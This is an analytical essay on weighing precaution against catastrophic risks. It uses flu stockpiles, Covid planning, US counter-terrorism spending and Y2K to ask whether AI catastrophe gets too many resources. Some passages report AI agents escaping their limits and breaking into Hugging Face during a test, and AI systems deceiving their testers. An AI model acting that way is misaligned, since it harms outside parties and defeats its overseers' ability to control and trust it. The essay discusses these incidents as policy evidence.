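Britain's stockpile of flu drugs cost about £80 million a year. Suppose a severe flu pandemic would kill 100,000 people in Britain and happens once in 33 years, the frequency the business case started from. If each life is valued at £2 million, the expected loss is about £6 billion a year, so the drugs pay for themselves if they prevent 1.3% of the deaths. If pandemics happen once a century, the drugs have to prevent 4%. The government could therefore justify a stockpile even with fairly poor evidence that the drugs save lives.

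The evidence for a larger stockpile was much weaker. The department's own business case found that covering half the population instead of a quarter added little if doctors could treat the most vulnerable people first. Officials doubted that doctors could do this and also wanted to maintain public confidence, so in 2011 they settled on 50%. Unlike the American officials of 1976, they had at least reconsidered their target, which had been 80%. It helped that Tamiflu had a shelf life of five years, later extended to seven, because the department had to decide regularly whether to replace it.

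### The wrong pandemic

Much of Britain's pandemic planning was specific to influenza. It included Tamiflu, which blocks an enzyme on the influenza virus and so was no use against Covid-19. Pandemic influenza was the government's top-rated civil emergency, ahead of coastal flooding and a major terrorist attack, according to UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*. The 2017 National Risk Register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only about 100 from other new infectious diseases, which it listed separately. Covid-19 belonged in the second category and killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

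In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It focused on coping with illness and deaths rather than stopping the virus from spreading, so officials had few plans for mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario and assess a wider range.

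The planners had good reason to worry about influenza, which had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Some of their work proved useful, including a draft emergency law for a flu pandemic. But the SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries and kill people, so planners could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic too. Even if they had believed there was an 80% chance that the next pandemic would be influenza, a plan that worked only for influenza would have had a 20% chance of failing.

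The high rating for a pandemic was correct, but it didn't help officials choose which kind to prepare for. The UK government now plans for "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. This approach covers more causes, though the main planning figure still comes from one scenario. A plan for a milder but longer pandemic might need fewer emergency beds and more support for people who can't work.

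### American counter-terrorism after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, recalled that every security expert had expected dozens more such attacks. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimate that extra domestic security cost the United States more than $1 trillion over the following decade. That figure includes indirect costs such as airport delays, but not the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

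By 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more than in 2001. To see whether this was worthwhile, Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. The yearly benefit of the new spending is then

number of attacks otherwise expected × loss from each × 0.45.

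Setting this equal to $75 billion gives the number of attacks that would have to be on the way each year for the spending to break even:

| Loss from each attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million, a high estimate for a small bombing | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion, about the cost of 9/11 | nearly one a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in a crowded city | one every 30 years |

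Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive. Outside war zones, Muslim extremists had killed about 200 to 300 people a year worldwide since 2001. One study estimated that airport delays caused at least 500 extra deaths a year on American roads, because people drove instead of flying.

The Cato Institute (2022), where Mueller is a senior fellow, makes a similar argument using lives alone. It divides the $72 billion spent on domestic counter-terrorism in 2016 by $15 million a life, and finds that the spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. Islamist, far-right and racist terrorists together have killed about a dozen people a year in the United States since 9/11.

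A defender of the spending could fairly object to comparing 4,800 with a dozen, since there may be so few deaths because the security works. But if all security measures together prevented 95% of deaths, as Mueller and Stewart assume, there would have been about 240 deaths a year without them, still far below 4,800.

Considering each size of attack separately is also misleading, because security spending can reduce several kinds of risk at once. Suppose that without this spending the United States would face twenty small bombings a year, an attack like 9/11 once a decade and a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear attack. The expected loss would be $72 billion a year, and removing 45% of it would be worth about $32 billion, less than half of what the spending costs. If the chance of a nuclear attack were 3% a year, the benefit would be about $77 billion and the spending would just pay for itself.

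The result therefore depends heavily on the rarest and worst event. But Mueller and Stewart point out that most of the money goes to protecting against much smaller attacks, such as bombings by individual amateurs. Security guards at a federal office building are unlikely to do much about a nuclear bomb, so a large nuclear risk would be a better reason to change the budget than to keep it as it was.

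The Department of Homeland Security did little to settle such questions. In 2010 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found that most of the department's risk analyses deserved only low confidence, except those for natural disasters. In one scoring method, analysts gave a possible target up to 80 points for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, plus up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. When government auditors asked the department to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container, it replied that the study would be too great a burden on its resources.

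The early spending is easier to defend than the later spending. In 2002, officials who believed that thousands of terrorists were in the country had good reason to act quickly. By 2005 the FBI had found no al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States, yet in 2009 the extra spending was still $75 billion a year. An agreed date for reviewing the estimate of 5,000 operatives would have given Congress a chance to cut the budget without admitting that the original decision was wrong.

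### When prevention looks like waste

When a feared disaster doesn't happen, either the precautions worked or there was little danger to begin with. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox, because successful prevention removes the most obvious evidence that it was needed.

The year-2000 computer bug is the usual example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

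A quiet day gave them little reason to think so. Suppose someone had believed beforehand that the bug was equally likely to be a serious danger or an exaggerated one. If it was serious, repairs gave a 95% chance of a quiet day, and if it was exaggerated, the chance was 99%. After the quiet day, the probability that the danger was serious is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%.

Sceptics argued more convincingly that countries that spent much less also had few failures. But some of those countries depended less on computers, and many used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that companies could safely have ignored the bug.

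Engineers can check more directly whether a repair was needed by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of the program and seeing if it fails. AI testers can similarly run a model in a simulation with its safeguards switched off, as the UK AI Security Institute did with some of the safeguards on OpenAI's Astra.

The paradox doesn't justify every precaution taken against a disaster that never happened. In 1976, swine flu didn't spread among people who had refused the vaccine or in countries without a vaccination programme, so the vaccine can't have been what stopped it. Anyone who credits a precaution with preventing a disaster should check what happened to people or places that went without it.

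### The influence of recent events

Officials in all these cases gave great weight to events that were recent or easy to picture. During the swine flu debate, Mathews sent colleagues copies of a new book about the 1918 pandemic and gave one to President Ford. By 2008, American spending on homeland security exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion. UK officials added cyber attacks on water systems to the government's 2026 risk register after reports of such attacks.

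It makes sense for governments to learn from a major attack, but it is hard to judge how much one event should change an estimate. If one attack like 9/11 happens in fifty years, the simplest estimate of its yearly chance is about 2%. The new American spending would break even on such attacks alone only if nearly one happened every year, about 40 times that rate.

Governments can also neglect a danger because nothing like it has happened to them recently. Britain had no large SARS outbreak in 2003, and its planners kept focusing on influenza. Governments could make a similar mistake with AI if the break-in at Hugging Face led them to prepare only for AI agents that hack computers. They might then neglect a gradual loss of control because it wouldn't begin with a dramatic incident.

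### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The 1976 experts' estimates of 2% to 20% had some basis in experience because three earlier pandemics were well recorded. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. AI policymakers can copy the better procedures from these cases, such as writing down what evidence would change a decision, but the cases don't show how likely an AI disaster is or how much to spend on preventing one.

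AI companies also create the hazard and can slow it down. Ford couldn't delay a virus while his advisers studied it, but OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 while it worked on safeguards. A government can require such a pause or make companies pay for the precautions. But it depends on those companies for much of its information, which can be difficult. In the dispute over Tamiflu, Roche held the trial data that independent researchers needed.

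AI changes faster than most of the dangers in these cases. A Tamiflu capsule stays usable for years and a Dutch dike for decades, but a safeguard that controls one AI model may fail on the next, only months later. A review every five years may be enough for a drug stockpile, but an AI safeguard could become useless years before its next review.

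## Is catastrophic AI risk getting too many resources today?

People who complain that catastrophic AI risk gets too many resources may mean money, political attention or restrictions on AI. A government can get each of these wrong separately, for example by spending too little on research while its ministers talk about extinction too often, or by funding research well but placing needless limits on AI companies. The House of Lords committee was mainly concerned with attention when it warned in 2024 about distraction from immediate risks. A company waiting to release a new model is more likely to complain about restrictions.

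### Money

The most useful recent figures cover charitable funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists these amounts:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
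| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

On these figures, funding will more than triple in a year. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A fuller version of the *AI safety funder bulletin* adds that most of the big funders have long been in the field, and that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from new donors.

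The data are poor. The compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The Longview figure for 2026 is double its total for the first six months. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of its $250 million will go to addressing harms that already exist.

Public spending is harder to add up. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, in addition to its research fund of up to £27 million. The US National Science Foundation planned a $20 million safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so adding public and charitable spending together would count that money twice.

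Spending by AI developers is the largest gap in the data, partly because there is no agreed definition of safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company that spends $5 billion a year on research could report $50 million of safety spending if it counted only work on catastrophic risks, or $1 billion if it counted everything that makes its models more reliable.

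AI investment is far larger than any of these sums. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the four companies' planned capital spending, most of which is probably for AI. The charitable total is about 1/400 of that. This ratio is a bad guide to how much to spend on safety, because investment might double if chips became twice as expensive, without making AI any more dangerous.

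However, the $1.8 billion is about six times what NASA requested in 2026 for planetary defence, which guards against another unlikely catastrophe. It is also more than the roughly $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI measures in the United States, but far less than the 1% of GDP that Jones thinks is usually justified.

There seems to be no comparable total for spending on present harms. Banks' fraud teams, social media moderators and discrimination lawyers all deal with harms that AI sometimes causes, but they rarely record how much of their work involves AI. Neither critics nor defenders of spending on catastrophic risk can therefore show whether it gets more money than present harms.

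The speed of the increase is a better reason to worry about waste. Funders can triple their grants in a year, faster than universities can triple the number of experienced researchers. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, asks how much money a coming "funding shock" could bring to the field and how much of it the field could use well. Some of the new money could pay for training and computing power, which would make later grants more useful.

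### Attention

Critics often say stories about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

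They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

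The existential headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Bold figures are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

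Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or barely changed, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger Study 3, but all the participants in that study were American, so the British half of the result still needs a second test. Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

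The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, but much weaker evidence about legislators. A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about bias. But if a parliamentary committee has 20 days for hearings and uses five on loss of control, it has only 15 left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

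*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds several of them doubtful. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction has increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment, and the investment then made people more afraid. Even if the talk did attract investors, that wouldn't show that anyone paid less attention to current harms.

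Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns based on them have not led to sustained public action, while concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. But a few chief executives can influence a government without a public campaign.

There is little evidence on policy agendas themselves. American state legislators introduced 700 bills related to AI in 2024, but that total doesn't show how many concerned catastrophes. The British government leaves loss of control off its public risk matrix, which gives little sign that it is preoccupied with that risk. The White House accord of September 2026, however, has "super intelligence" in its title. A researcher could learn more by counting hearings, officials and bills by subject before and after the 2026 incidents.

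### Restrictions and what they cost

The training pauses of 2026 were limited in scope. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, the pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. It still began releasing its Astra model on 3 September (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*).

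OpenAI went further in September, when it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate outside tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

There seems to be no public figure for what any of this cost, but a rough calculation with invented numbers shows the possible scale. If computers worth $10 million a day stood idle for two weeks, the company would lose $140 million. If a new model would have added 10% to annual sales of $50 billion, a three-month delay would cost $1.25 billion in sales. The real loss could be smaller because a company can use idle computers to serve existing customers.

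How much a delayed model would hurt everyone else depends on who would have used it. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* points out that most businesses are adopting AI slowly and using only modest capabilities, so they would hardly notice a short delay. Researchers might lose more. The same article mentions 722 manuscripts released by OpenAI, with claimed solutions to 377 open mathematical questions. Investors seem fairly relaxed. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* describes a slowdown as a threat to one of the two main sources of demand for computing power, but predicts that it would affect the investment boom only briefly, partly because existing models are already useful.

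Some leaders rejected a wider slowdown. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that companies didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). His argument is strongest when a company bears the harm from its own mistakes, but OpenAI did not bear all the harm in July, when its agents caused the damage at Hugging Face.

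Another common objection to pausing is that China would catch up. Mint reports that Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones. A two-week pause would shorten that lead only slightly, but a year-long American pause that China didn't match could erase it. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt by one country than against anything OpenAI did in 2026.

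### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticize AI risk probabilities, make the most developed case against building policy around an AI catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and they expect people to keep control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and more research could show whether it is.

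Their main reason is that organisations require an AI system to work reliably on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They accept that some AI systems already deceive their testers, but consider this an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

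They also object that measures against one scenario can make others worse. Governments that feared a superintelligent AI might allow only a few licensed companies to build powerful models. If many businesses then relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all. Network defenders could lose access to tools for finding weaknesses, while determined attackers built their own. A compromise wouldn't solve this, because open models might spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology but make a superintelligence harder to control if it isn't.

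Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand many kinds of shocks. They say early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government would help whatever happens with AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that resilience is useful against slower, more diffuse harms. They also want more research funding, including for questions that existing safety research neglects, such as how criminals actually use AI. So they object mainly to restrictions and would probably oppose a cut in the total research budget.

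The July break-in is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents whatever they were trying to do, which supports defending the targets of an attack. But nobody had trusted the agents with important decisions, and they did their damage during a test, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to catch bad behaviour safely.

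Spending money on a risk can also be worthwhile when the risk is speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative in the same sense. Astronomers were still right to spend telescope time finding out whether it would hit Earth. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves, so somebody has to watch for such a break.

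Getting governments to pay for resilience is also harder than recommending it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify letting governments block dangerous products. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. They say governments have delayed partly because politicians find it easier to justify rules for AI companies than changes across society.

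### Who gains from talk of catastrophe?

Some critics suspect that warnings of disaster help the companies that issue them. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote *Slippery slop* in response to calls from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. She argues that his warnings led to a proposal for companies to police themselves, with an exemption from competition law so they could slow down together. She compares this with Meta, which began governing itself around 2018, in her view mainly to keep regulators away, while concealing evidence that its products harmed teenagers.

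Competition is a real concern, because companies that are legally allowed to agree to slow down might also agree on other things that suit them. But Khan doesn't argue that AI is safe. She wants mandatory testing, independent supervision and enforcement of existing laws on negligence and defective products, all of which could also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes nearly the opposite criticism of an earlier Amodei essay, arguing that his proposals were too modest for the dangers he described. Both criticisms suggest that talk of catastrophe has so far led to fairly weak rules.

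A company's motives also don't determine whether its warning is true. Officials can check whether a proposed rule protects the public or mainly the company, for example by asking whether a smaller competitor could afford to comply and whether outsiders would see the test results. OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved its own model, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out.

### Why the spending may still be too small

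Supporters of more spending can accept much of this criticism. The possible losses are so large that $1.8 billion could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Most of that money also comes from donors, so it was not taken from hospital or flood defence budgets.

Many safeguards reduce both present and future risks. If a company limits an agent's permissions, the agent is less likely to delete customer records this year and less able to seize control of computers later. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI danger usually goes together with concern about others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms could also make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust what they read might handle a pandemic or a military crisis badly.

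The overlap has limits. Research into how a far more capable AI system might deceive its makers does little for someone rejected by a biased hiring program, and researchers can't spend the same hours on both problems.

The 2026 incidents also strengthened the case for some spending. Before July, a sceptic could say that large groups of agents escaping their limits and attacking outsiders existed only in stories. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* shows how far opinion can shift without accepting the most alarming claims. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still says that AI brings real risks and that software doesn't need a mind to do terrible damage. It expects the necessary measures to be less sweeping than either side suggests.

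### Would it be worth funding at a tenth of the probability?

People will go on disagreeing about the chance of an AI catastrophe, often by a factor of ten or more. A reader can allow for this by asking whether a budget item would still be worth its cost if the probability were ten times lower. In this invented example, a bounded loss of control would cost £100 billion and has a 2% chance of happening over five years:

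| Budget item | Cost | Benefit at 2% | Benefit at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting that prevents 10% of the expected loss | £10 million | £200 million | £20 million |
| Hospital backups that also help in other computer failures | £100 million | £180 million | £144 million |
| A specialist team that prevents 20% of the expected loss | £100 million | £400 million | £40 million |
| A year's halt to advanced training that prevents half of it | £5 billion | £1 billion | £100 million |

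Incident reporting and hospital backups pass. The specialist team fails at 0.2%, but that isn't a reason to refuse it. It breaks even at 0.5% and is a very good purchase at 2%, so its supporters need to show that the chance is at least 0.5%. The halt isn't worth its cost even at 2%. It would pass at 0.2% only if the possible loss were at least £5 trillion, so anyone proposing it has to argue for a much worse disaster than the one in this example.

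The same test applies to the $1.8 billion that charitable funders expect to give in 2026. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, which count only American lives, the money is well spent if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 360,000. If that chance is 1% over the decade, the grants must remove about 0.03% of the risk, and if it is 0.1%, about 0.3%. Nobody has measured whether they do, but even the higher figure seems a modest goal for a year's work by a whole research field.
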